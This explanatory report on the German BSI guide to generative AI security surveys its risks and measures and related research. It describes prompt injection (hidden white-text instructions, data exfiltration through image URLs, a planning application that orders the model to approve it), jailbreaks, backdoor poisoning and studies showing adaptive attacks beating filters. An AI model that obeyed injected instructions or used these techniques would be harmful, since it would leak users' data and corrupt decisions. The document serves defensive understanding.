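# The German BSI report "Generative AI Models: Opportunities and Risks for Industry and Authorities"

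## What is the BSI report, and how has it changed since 2023?

*Generative AI Models: Opportunities and Risks for Industry and Authorities* is a guide to the IT security of generative AI, meaning AI models that produce text, images or video. Its publisher, the Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI), is Germany's national cybersecurity agency. The guide first appeared in May 2023 and covered only the language models behind chatbots. The BSI revised it in spring 2024 and again in January 2025. The current text, version 2.0, lists 28 risks and 20 countermeasures and includes a table that links the two.

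The agency had worked on AI for some years before that. In 2019 it set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence, which, according to the BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* page, coordinates the development of test criteria and methods for AI systems and acts as the federal government's point of contact on AI. An early result was AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for judging the security of AI services in the cloud. The guide to generative AI, by contrast, sets no pass mark and cannot be used for certification. According to idw, a German science news service, the BSI published it partly because of a February 2023 report by researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, on weaknesses in chatbots embedded in other applications.

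### Whom the guide addresses and what weight it carries

*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), the English text of version 2.0, is written for companies and public authorities that are considering using generative AI in their own work. It is meant to raise basic awareness of security and to provide material for a risk analysis, which each organisation then has to carry out itself. Not every risk will matter in every case, and how much risk is tolerable depends on the application and its users. The list of risks is not meant to be complete. Even an organisation that implements every measure may still face some risk, partly because certain weaknesses result from how the models work and can't be removed without making the models less useful.

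The report's recommendations come in two strengths. "Should" means that the BSI strongly advises the measure or a comparable one, while "can" marks a sensible addition that an organisation may leave out. For example, under M17 of version 2.0, users and operators *should* keep the rights of an application built on a language model to the necessary minimum. Under M19, they *can* set up detailed logging, so it is optional.

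The report marks each measure with letters for the people it concerns: D for developers, O for operators and U for users. The BSI also defines a fourth group, attackers, but assigns them no measures. It defines developers broadly, to include anyone who adapts a model to a specific use, even by writing instructions for a chatbot. An authority that buys access to a finished model and configures it to answer citizens' enquiries is therefore a developer, although it has trained nothing and has no say over such matters as the choice of training data, which several measures marked D address.

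The BSI expressly makes no statements about data protection in the legal sense. It uses the term "privacy attacks" as the technical literature does, to cover the extraction of any sensitive data, including trade secrets. An organisation that has worked through all 20 measures still needs a separate review under data protection law.

### The technical terms

A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, up to about a trillion of them according to Alt and colleagues. The network uses the text so far to compute how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step, without checking whether the resulting sentence is true.

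Developers usually train such a model in two phases. In the first, the network learns from enormous collections of text to predict the parts it has not yet seen. This is called self-supervised training because the text itself supplies the right answers. In the second phase, *fine-tuning*, developers use a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples to fit the model to particular tasks. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a form of fine-tuning in which people rate the model's outputs. Developers use these ratings to train a second model, which the BSI calls the evaluation model, and then use its scores to train the first model further.

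An operator can also steer a finished model without changing its weights, usually with a *system prompt*. This is a set of instructions placed before the user's input, such as to reply in German or to discuss only the company's products. Alt and colleagues call this "instruction-tuning", though in machine learning the term normally means fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, an image or a video. Similar content gets similar numbers, so software can search by meaning, finding stored passages whose numbers are close to those of a question. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) often uses such a search. The application finds relevant passages in a document store and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model can use information from a source such as a company's handbook without having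 been trained on it.

Image generators take text, images or both and return an image. At the time of version 2.0, most were diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step, or generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Video generators generally build on image generators. Because captioned images are plentiful but captioned videos are scarce, developers use captioned images to train the model to link words with pictures, then use uncaptioned videos to train it on how things move. Separate models then raise the resolution and frame rate. Most video generators did not yet produce sound in early 2025, so Alt and colleagues consider only the picture.

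### Three versions

The dates of the guide differ between languages, which explains why citations of the same version disagree.

| Version | Date on the document | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 May 2023 (German), 15 May 2023 (English) | LLMs | Running text, with measures beside each group of risks |
| 1.1 | 27 March 2024 (German), 4 April 2024 (English) | LLMs | 28 numbered risks, one chapter of measures, cross-reference table |
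| 2.0 | 17 January 2025 (English) | LLMs, image and video generators | 28 risks and 20 measures, reordered by life cycle |

DataGuidance's *Germany* (2024), a notice from a regulatory news service, reports that the BSI announced version 1.1 on 10 April 2024. The web page for version 2.0, the BSI's *Generative AI Models* (2025), is dated 21 January 2025. On that page, the BSI promises continuous updates and names audio generators as a possible next subject. As of December 2026, the BSI does not appear to have released a later version. It has continued to publish on AI, including a draft audit framework in July 2026, which the security firm usd reported in *A5* (2026).

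Version 1.0, the BSI's *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* ("Large AI Language Models", 2023), is short and doesn't number its risks. It covers the risks of using an LLM, then how criminals could misuse one, then the problems of developing one securely, with countermeasures directly after the risks they address. The countermeasures for ordinary use fill a single paragraph and amount to telling users about the weaknesses and editing machine-written text by hand, while each type of attack has its own list. This arrangement also leads to repetition. The advice to train the model further so that it avoids certain outputs appears under both privacy attacks and indirect prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document for the model to read).

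Version 1.1 of *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024) moved all countermeasures into one chapter and added a table showing which of them counter which risks. It also added diagrams showing when in a model's life a risk arises or a measure has to take effect. It numbered the risks in three categories: proper use (R1 to R11), misuse (R12 to R18) and attacks (R19 to R28). Several of these risks were not in the 2023 text, including the theft of a model by systematic querying and the recovery of a text from its embedding. The revision also introduced definitions of developers, operators, users and attackers, and a warning that residual risk may remain after all measures are in place, which is missing from the disclaimer of version 1.0.

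The BSI also renamed the group of attacks in which someone alters an input so that a model mishandles it. In 2023 it called these "adversarial attacks" and treated indirect prompt injection as a special case. It later called the whole group "evasion attacks", but the two headings cover much the same material.

Version 1.1 already had the broader title but covered only LLMs. The German text, the BSI's *Generative KI-Modelle* (2024), explains that the agency meant to extend the document step by step. Version 2.0 was the first such extension. It describes most risks and measures in general terms first, then adds details for text, images or video where necessary. The guide also became much longer. The closing summary begins on page 19 in version 1.0, on page 28 in the English version 1.1 and on page 54 in version 2.0.

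The BSI used a language model, which it does not name, to help translate both English editions (1.1 and 2.0) faster. The agency says it considered two risks from its own list. Confidentiality was not a concern because the document was public anyway, and staff proofread and verified the English text before publication to catch invented or otherwise wrong content.

### Why there are still 28 risks

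Version 2.0 covers two new kinds of model but still lists 28 risks, the same number as version 1.1. Its concordance shows that it merges two pairs of older entries and adds two new ones. It combines "Lack of up-to-dateness" (R3 in version 1.1) with the entry on poor quality and invented content to form R4, because it treats being up to date as part of quality. It also moves the tendency of LLMs to interpret any text as an instruction (R8 in version 1.1) into the entry on incorrect responses to inputs, now R3. The new entries are R18, knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in the document store of a RAG system, and R21, poisoning through the components that process an input before it reaches the model.

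Version 2.0 also redefined two other risks without changing the total number. Version 1.1 had classified manipulated inputs by technique, with one risk for small changes to a text and one for prompt injections. Version 2.0 classifies them by situation, with R26 covering users who manipulate a model directly and R27 covering texts altered to get past an automated filter, such as one for hate speech.

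The number of risks from proper use fell from eleven to nine, while misuse risks stayed at seven and attacks rose from ten to twelve. One of the mergers made an important property of LLMs less prominent. Indirect prompt injection works because an LLM does not distinguish instructions from other text. Version 1.1 gave this property its own heading, but version 2.0 covers it in the LLM-specific part of R3, along with spelling mistakes and unwanted purchases.

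Within each category, the risks now follow the life cycle of a model, from planning through data collection and development to operation. Poisoning of training data, for example, moved from R26 to R17, the first of the attacks, because it happens before the model exists. Every risk has a new number as a result, and some of the changes could cause mistakes. R28 meant the poisoning of an evaluation model in version 1.1 but means indirect prompt injection in version 2.0. An organisation with a risk register from 2024 has to convert every entry. The concordance is meant for this, but it doesn't cover the countermeasures, which the BSI also reordered.

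### Advice from 2023 that is no longer among the measures

Some recommendations in version 1.0 are not among the 20 measures of version 2.0. The most substantial of these concern forged messages. In 2023 the BSI argued that people had long authenticated messages without noticing it, for example by spotting the spelling mistakes in a phishing email or recognising a colleague's style. LLMs write without mistakes and imitate style, so these clues are no longer reliable. The BSI proposed supplementing them with explicit technical proof. A bank or a chief executive, for example, could sign messages cryptographically so that recipients could check who had sent them. The BSI conceded that this takes effort, that few organisations did it and that users would need instruction. Against "CEO fraud", where a criminal poses as the head of a company to make an employee transfer money, it suggested mandatory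 confirmation of payment orders over a separate, authenticated channel.

Version 2.0 still covers CEO fraud, under R11, but no longer links it to cryptographic signatures. Signatures appear only in a passing reference to classic IT security and, under M5, as protection for training data and models. The measures that Alt and colleagues now assign to R11 mostly act on the model that produces the forgery, through its training, its filters or the rules of access to it. A company that receives a forged email controls none of these when the criminal uses their own model. General security guidance may well fill the gap, and the BSI refers readers to its IT-Grundschutz catalogue for such matters, but the two suggestions from 2023 would help a finance department more directly.

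Version 1.0 also included the question of whether a task needs an LLM at all, which should come before choosing a model. For decisions with serious consequences, in areas such as medicine, credit, parole or hiring, the BSI advised organisations to consider a simpler model whose reasoning people can inspect directly, such as a decision tree. For answering questions from documents, it mentioned systems that mark the relevant passage in the original instead of writing a new answer. In version 2.0, M1 contains a long list of questions for selecting a generative model and M2 lists many methods for explaining how such models behave, but neither includes the option of not using one.

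The BSI has also removed two shorter pieces of advice that it gave in 2023. One was that authorities must not process classified information through an external LLM service without further safeguards. The other, on indirect prompt injection, was blunter than the current report: the only sure protection was to reduce the model to the one task at hand, even though it would lose most of its general abilities.

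## Which risks does the report describe, and how do they arise?

Alt and colleagues group the 28 risks in version 2.0 by cause. *Proper use* (R1 to R9) covers risks that arise without anyone intending harm. *Misuse* (R10 to R16) covers people using a working model to harm others. *Attacks* (R17 to R28) are attempts to manipulate a model, copy it or get at its data. The same damage can appear in more than one category because it can have different causes. For example, a false sentence in a company's annual report may be an accident (R4), a deliberate fake (R10) or the result of a planted document (R18).

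The BSI distinguishes misuse of AI from attacks on AI in the sense of IT security. When a fraudster has a chatbot write a phishing email, the chatbot writes text on request, as designed, but for a harmful purpose. An attacker makes the model malfunction or extracts something it was not meant to reveal.

Defenders can use the same abilities. Alt and colleagues list several opportunities for IT security, including explaining security notices, filtering spam and phishing, searching code for known vulnerabilities, writing firewall rules and looking for anomalies in system logs. Image generators can produce picture puzzles that keep bots out of websites, and training images that make other AI models more robust. Several of these uses have related risks. A generated firewall rule may be insecure (R6), criminals can also search code for vulnerabilities (R12), and attackers can reword a text to get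 it past a filter (R27).

### What can go wrong in proper use

Dependence on the provider (R1) arises because few organisations have the hardware and data to train and run a large model. Many therefore rent access from a specialised company. They then can't control whether the service stays available, what goes into the training data or which safeguards the provider builds in, and they often know too little about these things to judge the risk.

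Invented content, or hallucination (R4), arises because a likely continuation can be false even if every training text was true. Errors in the training data and poor inputs make the problem worse. A model without access to current data also has no information about last week's news, but it will usually answer a question about it anyway. The invented content is as well written as the rest of the output, and Alt and colleagues single out references to scientific publications that do not exist. Image generators make similar mistakes with body parts and shadows, and video generators also have to keep their content consistent from one frame to the next.

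Insecure code (R6) has a similar cause. A model trained on existing programs can reproduce their vulnerabilities, and it may use libraries that have become outdated since its training. Problematic and biased outputs (R5) also come from the training data, which is too large to check completely. The data includes personal data, copyrighted works and hate speech, and the model can reproduce them. Imbalances in the data lead to stereotypes, for example in generated pictures of people in certain professions.

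Two further risks make all of these harder to notice. Many models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same input can produce different results, and nobody can easily trace why a model gave a particular answer (R7). Automation bias (R8) arises when people take fluent, coherent text as a sign of competence and stop checking it. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily prevent this, because readers who rarely find errors have less reason to look for them.

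Model collapse (R9) can occur when some content is heavily over-represented in the training data. The model then learns a distorted picture of the world, and its outputs become repetitive, one-sided or incoherent. Alt and colleagues expected this to happen more often because developers collect training data from the internet, which contains more and more AI output. A model trained on such output can reproduce the earlier model's distortions and add its own. Image generators can collapse after only a few rounds of such training.

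### How people misuse a working model

Generative AI makes forgery easier. One person can produce the same false story in many styles, lengths and languages, and the variety makes it more believable (R10). Someone fabricating evidence can use image tools to alter part of a genuine photograph or extend it beyond its edges, and can use some video generators to continue a real clip. People who expect fakes everywhere may also start to dismiss genuine material.

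Impersonation (R11) is a special case of R10. Criminals can give a model public information about their target, for instance from professional networks, and have it write a message in the style of the target's boss. Alt and colleagues also expected forged video to threaten identity checks in which a person turns their head and holds an ID document up to the camera, especially when picture quality is low.

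Re-identification (R13) relies on a model's ability to link information from different sources. In the BSI's example, a court publishes a decision with the names blacked out, but the text still mentions places, companies and reference numbers. If news articles about the case were in the training data, the model may be able to supply the names.

LLMs can also help criminals learn about vulnerabilities (R12) and write malicious code (R14). In January 2025, the BSI saw no evidence of a noticeable increase in malware due to LLMs, because antivirus programs would often recognise the generated code and spreading malware successfully takes expertise that a model could hardly replace. It added that it is difficult to prove afterwards that an LLM wrote a piece of code, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring.

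One example of misuse involves software packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public libraries (R15). An attacker looks for a common programming problem that nobody has solved and asks an LLM which package would help. The model names one that does not exist. The attacker then writes a malicious package, gives it the invented name and uploads it to a public library. Later, a developer with the same problem asks the same model, gets the same answer and installs the package. The scheme works because a model may invent the same name repeatedly in similar contexts. The attacker exploits this hallucination (R4) and relies on the developer's trust (R8). The attack requires no tampering with the model and no improper use by the developer.

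R16, which concerns applications that run model-written code, fits the misuse class less well. In the BSI's example, a user types a question into a website that solves mathematical problems, an LLM turns the question into a program, and the website runs it. An attacker can enter input that makes the model write a program that encrypts a connected database or extracts its contents. This presumably counts as misuse because the model is generating code on request, but the attack targets the operator's own system. The report notes that such cases often involve prompt injections, which it lists among the attacks.

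### Four ways for data to leak

"The AI leaked our data" can mean at least four different things.

| Risk | What leaks | Who obtains it | Why it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | What users enter, or let the model read | The provider or the maker of an add-on | Data goes to an outside service in normal use |
| R22 | Training data | Someone who queries the model | The model has memorised it |
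| R23 | Texts, images or videos stored or sent as embeddings | Someone who gets hold of the embeddings | The numbers preserve much of the content |
| R25 | System prompts, other people's chats, stored documents | Someone who manipulates the application's inputs | The model can read the data while it operates |

R2 can arise without an attacker. The provider may be able to read the inputs and use them for further training, depending on its terms and applicable law. If the model manages a person's emails, the risk extends to those emails. Some image generators publish their results by default, together with the input and the username. Two BSI employees, Alef and Ibisch (2026), cite OpenAI's terms of use as an example in *Risiken (generativer) KI* ("Risks of (Generative) AI"), their slides for local authorities. The terms allow OpenAI to use inputs and outputs to develop its services. The slides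 also cite a press report that the head of the US cybersecurity agency had uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT.

Embedding inversion (R23) can recover text from its stored embedding, even though the embedding is unreadable to people and may look encrypted. An attacker who has the embeddings and enough pairs of texts and matching embeddings can train a model to reconstruct the original text, for instance by adjusting a guessed text until its embedding matches the stolen one. This matters to companies that keep their documents as embeddings in a database run by an outside provider.

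R25 covers data that the model receives during operation. Anything in the model's input can appear in its output, including the system prompt and the passages that a RAG system adds from stored documents. Attackers want the system prompt because it helps them prepare further manipulation. They often use indirect prompt injection to obtain another person's chat.

The BSI also lists model theft (R24) among the privacy attacks, although the attacker copies a model's ability rather than private information. In its example, someone has a large commercial model summarise many texts, trains their own small model on the texts and summaries, and sells that model's services more cheaply.

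### How much training data can an attacker recover?

The BSI's account of how training data can be reconstructed (R22) relies partly on a study of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 text samples with the model and looked for those to which GPT-2 assigned a suspiciously high probability, for example compared with the probability from a smaller model or with how well a compression program could shorten the text. They selected 1,800 candidates, checked them by web search and with OpenAI's help, and found that 604 contained memorised training text. These included 46 with names of individuals outside the news and 32 with contact details, half of which belonged to private persons.

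Alt and colleagues conclude from this and related work that training data can be reconstructed even if it appears only once or a few times. The GPT-2 study supports this less strongly than it seems to. Some memorised strings occurred in only one document, but the random strings for which Carlini and colleagues give counts appeared between 10 and 311 times within a single document. Repetition clearly increased memorisation, as did model size.

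Later work extracted training data from commercial chatbots. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, spent $200 on queries that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style, and recovered more than 10,000 pieces of training text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of well-known books and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, Gemini 76.8%, Grok 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. This book was an extreme case, as most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books tested yielded 10% or less.

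Such figures should be compared with a baseline, because a good model can also guess common phrases it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the open model OLMo 2 on Wikipedia passages from before and after the end of its training. When the passage to be completed was only ten tokens (words or word fragments) long, the model reproduced 7.5% of the older passages and 1.8% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent leaks were therefore guesses. When the passage was 50 tokens long, there were almost no such false alarms.

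They also found that much of what a model memorises is impractical for an attacker to extract. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 68% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12% of the book could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The 12% figure matters more for trade secrets, but it may not for copyright. Ahmed and colleagues point to a German ruling, then under appeal, that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy.

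Many companies fine-tune a model on their own records, and the BSI considers R22 especially critical when those records are sensitive. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether four small models would reproduce such data. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times, then gave each model the text that preceded an item and checked whether it supplied the rest. With ordinary training, two of the models reproduced at least half of the items that had occurred ten times. The third model reached that level only at 50 repetitions, and the fourth, which Google had pretrained with a privacy-protecting method, did not reach it even at 50. Larger models may behave differently, but a customer's email address can easily occur ten times in a company's support files.

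### Why models follow instructions from strangers

An application built on an LLM typically joins the system prompt, the user's input and any fetched web pages or documents into one text, which the model continues. Because the model does not separate instructions from other text (R3), it may follow a command anywhere in that text, even if the command's author meant no harm. For example, a model asked to summarise a web page may treat an imperative sentence on the page as an instruction.

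In direct prompt manipulation (R26), the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its rules. The BSI calls this jailbreaking if developers have trained the rules into the model, and prompt injection if the rules are in the system prompt. In its example of prompt injection, a chatbot is instructed to write only harmless text that it "is convinced" is correct. The chatbot refuses to write an article claiming that, according to science, cats are dogs, but writes it after the user repeats the request and declares the earlier rules void. The operator's rule was still in the prompt, but the model gave it no special priority over the other text. In the jailbreaking example, an image generator refuses to show a health minister smoking, but produces the picture when the user embeds the request in a harmless story.

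Attackers can also disguise the wording with misspellings, rare synonyms or similar-looking characters. They can place text inside an image, for example on a T-shirt, or in a single frame of a video. They use the same methods against automated filters (R27), changing a text so slightly that human readers still understand it the same way.

With indirect prompt injection (R28), the user is the victim. In one of the BSI's examples, an attacker places an instruction on a web page in white letters on a white background to collect email addresses for phishing. A visitor can't see it, but a browser tool that summarises the page reads it. The summary then includes a suggestion to enter an email address in a field on the page. The attack also works with visible text. In another example, the maker of a paid game uploads a 20-page data sheet to a gaming forum and hides an instruction to praise the game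 on a middle page, which hardly anyone reads. Teenagers who use an LLM to search the forum get a recommendation for the game, although similar games are free.

A misleading recommendation is a nuisance, but the consequences can be far worse. According to Alt and colleagues, they can be very critical if three conditions come together:

- the LLM processes information from insecure sources
- it has access to sensitive information
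- there is a channel through which that information can leak

An email assistant can easily meet all three, since it reads messages from strangers, has access to the mailbox and can send mail. Data may also leak through a less obvious channel. If a chat window automatically loads images from the internet, a manipulated model can put confidential text into the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the chat window then sends the text to the attacker when it requests the image.

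Alef and Ibisch present the same three conditions to local authorities under the name "Lethal Trifecta". These conditions describe data theft, but another example they give shows a serious outcome that doesn't require all three. A homeowner applies for permission to build an extension and includes a sentence in the documents saying that there is nothing more to check and the authority must approve the application at once. An LLM that assesses the application follows this instruction and approves the extension. This leaks no secret and requires no channel to the outside, so an authority that has closed every such channel can still end up with a manipulated decision.

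### Five entry points for poisoning

Poisoning means tampering with a system in advance so that it misbehaves later. Attackers often aim to create a backdoor, which makes the model give a response they have chosen when a trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the input. The model otherwise works normally, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger. The BSI distinguishes five places where an attacker can intervene, three of which affect the model itself.

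The earliest point of attack is the training data (R17). Developers automatically collect much of it from the internet, often without thorough checks. An attacker can publish new pages for them to collect, or break into an existing website and change its content just long enough for the altered version to enter the dataset. An attacker can also corrupt the data indirectly, through the tools developers use to improve it, such as translation programs or models that write image captions.

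Model and weight poisoning (R19) can happen when people share finished models through public repositories. Someone can download a model, change its weights or fine-tune it on harmful material, and upload it again. They can also hide executable code in the model's file. It is hard to find out who introduced a flaw because many people and companies may have worked on the model.

Risk R20 concerns manipulation of the evaluation model, whose scores guide fine-tuning. If developers take this model from a public source, it may already be manipulated, and they then pass the manipulation on to their own model. If they build it from users' ratings, an attacker can submit many false ratings and change what the main model learns to treat as a good answer.

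The remaining two entry points do not involve changing the main model's weights. In knowledge poisoning (R18), an attacker places false texts in the document store, and the model repeats them when someone asks a matching question. Indirect prompt injection also works through documents that the model reads, but the planted text gives the model instructions instead of false facts. R21 concerns the components that prepare the input. For instance, many image generators use an LLM to expand a short request into a detailed description. If an attacker has manipulated that LLM to always add a certain brand name, the brand will appear in the pictures even though the user never mentioned it and the image generator itself works correctly.

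## What does the report tell organisations to do, and how far does that protect them?

The 20 measures in version 2.0 range from choosing a model to checking what it writes. Suppose a public authority plans an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the authority's internal files and can send replies. Under the BSI's definitions, the authority is both operator and developer, and its staff are users. Measures for all three groups therefore apply to it, though it can't carry out all of them itself.

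### The 20 measures by stage

The letters show who has to act: developers (D), operators (O) or users (U).

| Stage | Measures |
|---|---|
| Choosing | M1 selection of model and operator (O, U) |
| Data and training | M4 data management (D), M5 integrity of data and models (D), M6 data quality (D), M7 protection of sensitive data (D, U), M8 RLHF (D, U), M10 protection against model theft (D) |
| Robustness and testing | M2 explainability (O, D), M3 detection of AI-generated content (O, D), M9 robustness (O, D), M11 tests (O, D, U) |
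| Inputs and outputs | M12 input filters (O, D), M13 output filters (O, D), M14 RAG (O, D) |
| Access and rights | M15 access to the model (O), M17 rights of the application (O, U) |
| Daily use | M16 informing users (O, D, U), M18 care with sensitive data (O, U), M19 logging (O, U), M20 review of outputs (U) |

M1 lists 16 questions, such as where the training data came from, how the provider tested the model and which risks remain. These questions are the main way for an authority that rents a finished model to find out whether the provider has taken the measures in the second row.

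Some of those measures make tampering harder. Under M5, developers can collect web pages at varying times, so that they probably won't collect a page during the brief period when an attacker has altered it. They should also avoid file formats such as Pickle, which can carry executable code. M6 includes removing duplicate data, which models tend to memorise.

For sensitive training data, M7 includes *differential privacy*. Developers add random noise during training, for example to the changes in the weights, so that no single record has much influence on the finished model. In the standard definition, adding or removing one record may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection but more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. Alt and colleagues warn that finding suitable settings is hard and takes considerable resources.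 The authority in the example can avoid the problem by not training a model on its files.

In *adversarial training* (M9), developers prepare a model for manipulation attempts. They collect or compute inputs that make it misbehave, pair them with harmless answers and train the model on the pairs. Under M11, organisations should test regularly and whenever new attacks become known. They should also consider red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. For an LLM, the tests should cover the whole application, including all its interfaces.

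Filters can check the model's inputs (M12) and outputs (M13) during operation. An input filter can be a separate model trained to recognise manipulative text. Developers can also surround the user's input with random characters to help the model distinguish it from injected instructions. An output filter can replace a harmful answer with a standard one or warn the reader about a web address.

With RAG (M14), the search can check access rights and give the model only documents that the user may see. Alt and colleagues advise against enforcing these rights through written instructions to the model, because attackers can override such instructions. The search software has to withhold restricted documents so that the model never receives them.

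Under M17, operators and users should give an application only the rights it needs. Operators can also require a user's consent before critical actions, for instance through a confirmation button, and show which passage of text prompted the action. Because the BSI makes this confirmation optional ("can"), an organisation that follows only the strong recommendations could let an assistant send email unsupervised, unless the organisation considers the replies critical enough for human review under M20.

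The remaining measures mostly concern people. Employers should set binding rules on which AI services staff may use, for what purposes and with which data (M16). Users should be careful about what they enter and which data they let the model access (M18).

The list doesn't replace ordinary IT security, for which the BSI refers to IT-Grundschutz, AIC4 and C5 (a catalogue of criteria for cloud services in general).

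### What the cross-reference table can tell a reader

The BSI's cross-reference table has a row for each risk and a column for each measure. A cross means that the measure either makes the risk less likely or limits the damage, but the table doesn't show which. The table works well as a checklist of measures to consider for each risk, but it doesn't help readers choose among them because it gives no weights, costs or priorities.

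M1 has a cross for 27 of the 28 risks and M11 for 25, because an organisation can ask a provider about almost any weakness or test for it, but neither step removes the weakness by itself. Having more crosses also doesn't mean that a risk is under better control. For example, the reconstruction of training data (R22) has 13, while automation bias (R8) has only two, for explainability (M2) and informing users (M16).

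Alt and colleagues acknowledge that the assignments are not always clear-cut. Some gaps are surprising. For example, M14 has no cross for the extraction of stored information (R25), although its text explains how to withhold documents from people who are not allowed to see them.

The table also leaves out the harm a measure can do. M14 has crosses for four risks, including invented content (R4), which it can reduce by letting the model draw on real documents. But attackers can plant false documents in the store the model draws on (R18). Readers who go straight to the table will miss this warning, which the BSI gives in its introduction to the measures.

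### Four risks of the email assistant

| Risk | How it arises in the example | Measures with a cross |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | Emails and internal files go to the model's provider | M1, M4, M7, M12, M15 to M18 |
| R18 | Someone gets a false text into the files that the assistant searches | M1, M2, M9, M11 |
| R25 | A reply contains the system prompt or another citizen's data | M1, M8, M9, M11 to M13, M15 to M19 |
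| R28 | An email contains an instruction that the assistant follows | M1, M2, M8, M9, M11 to M13, M15 to M17, M19, M20 |

None of the four measures for R18 controls who may add documents to the store. The BSI covers this in its general advice on access rights, but in this case it matters more than any of the four measures. If the authority automatically files incoming email in the store the assistant searches, anyone can plant a text there by emailing it.

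R28 and R25 can occur together, for example when a stranger uses an email to instruct the assistant to look up another citizen's file and include it in the reply. The assistant meets all three of the BSI's conditions for critical damage. Limiting access to the model (M15) helps little here, because the attacker doesn't need an account and the authority has to accept email from everyone.

The table marks twelve countermeasures against R28. It doesn't show which of them deserve most of the budget, so the authority has to look at tests to find out.

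### How well do filters and trained resistance work?

The BSI expects its recommendations to give limited protection. Its report notes that attackers can get round an output filter by asking for encoded text, and that no known method completely and reliably prevents manipulated inputs.

Later tests support this view. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used a great deal of computing power. Two of the defences make the user's task stand out from other text, one of them with special markers much like those in M12. These two had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model its developers had trained to resist injections,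 the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four filters failed in more than 90% of cases and the fourth in 71%.

The attacker in these tests was very strong and even received the filters' confidence scores. The results are evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but not necessarily against all adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues point out that image models became more robust when developers kept searching for new attacks during training.

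A competition with a simulated email assistant is closer to the authority's case. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message the user had not requested. The participants knew how the defences worked. One successful email read like a note from a stressed colleague who needed a confirmation sent and promised pizza and beer in return.

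Fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 attempts in the first round succeeded, but some teams got through after repeated attempts. One task was to steal a profit forecast from another email. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of the teams that tried this task eventually got past a text classifier, 32% got past a second language model that judged each email, and 17% got past all the defences combined. Across the first round, successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts against the classifier and 506 against the second model. The organisers then strengthened the defences, and in the second round no team got past all of them combined on GPT-4o-mini, though that round no longer included the data theft task.

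The choice of model also affects how often attacks succeed, which supports M1. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition, which collected about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability and resistance were only weakly related, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the most resistant.

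Even a 0.5% success rate is high for a public email address. If each email independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 200 would succeed would be 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Real attackers would probably succeed less often per email than the participants, who could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

Filtering worked best when ordinary program code did the checking. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to try to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while application code that checked each answer let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check suits a few known secrets, such as passwords, but the authority can't list every sentence in its files that a particular citizen must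 not see.

An organisation might also use a detector of AI text (M3) to catch machine-written phishing emails. Detectors look for statistical regularities or for watermarks, which are patterns that a model's provider builds into the text. Alt and colleagues report low success rates, above all for short or slightly altered texts, and advise treating the result only as an indication. The detector studies they cite date from 2023 or earlier, so newer detectors may be more accurate. But even a perfect detector wouldn't distinguish attacks from legitimate messages, because an honest citizen may use a chatbot to write an application and an attacker may type a prompt injection by hand.

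### Do limited rights work better?

If an application has few rights, an attacker may still fool the model, but the model can do less damage. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with filtering. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as paying bills and booking travel. A language model improved each attack over six rounds, using only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant and no defence, 52.4% of the adapted attacks worked. The table shows the success rates with four of the defences.

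| Defence | Approach | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A forged bill shows why the filters failed. It listed a new account number as an ordinary payment detail, and none of its sentences looked like a command. PIGuard let the bill through, and the assistant paid the attacker.

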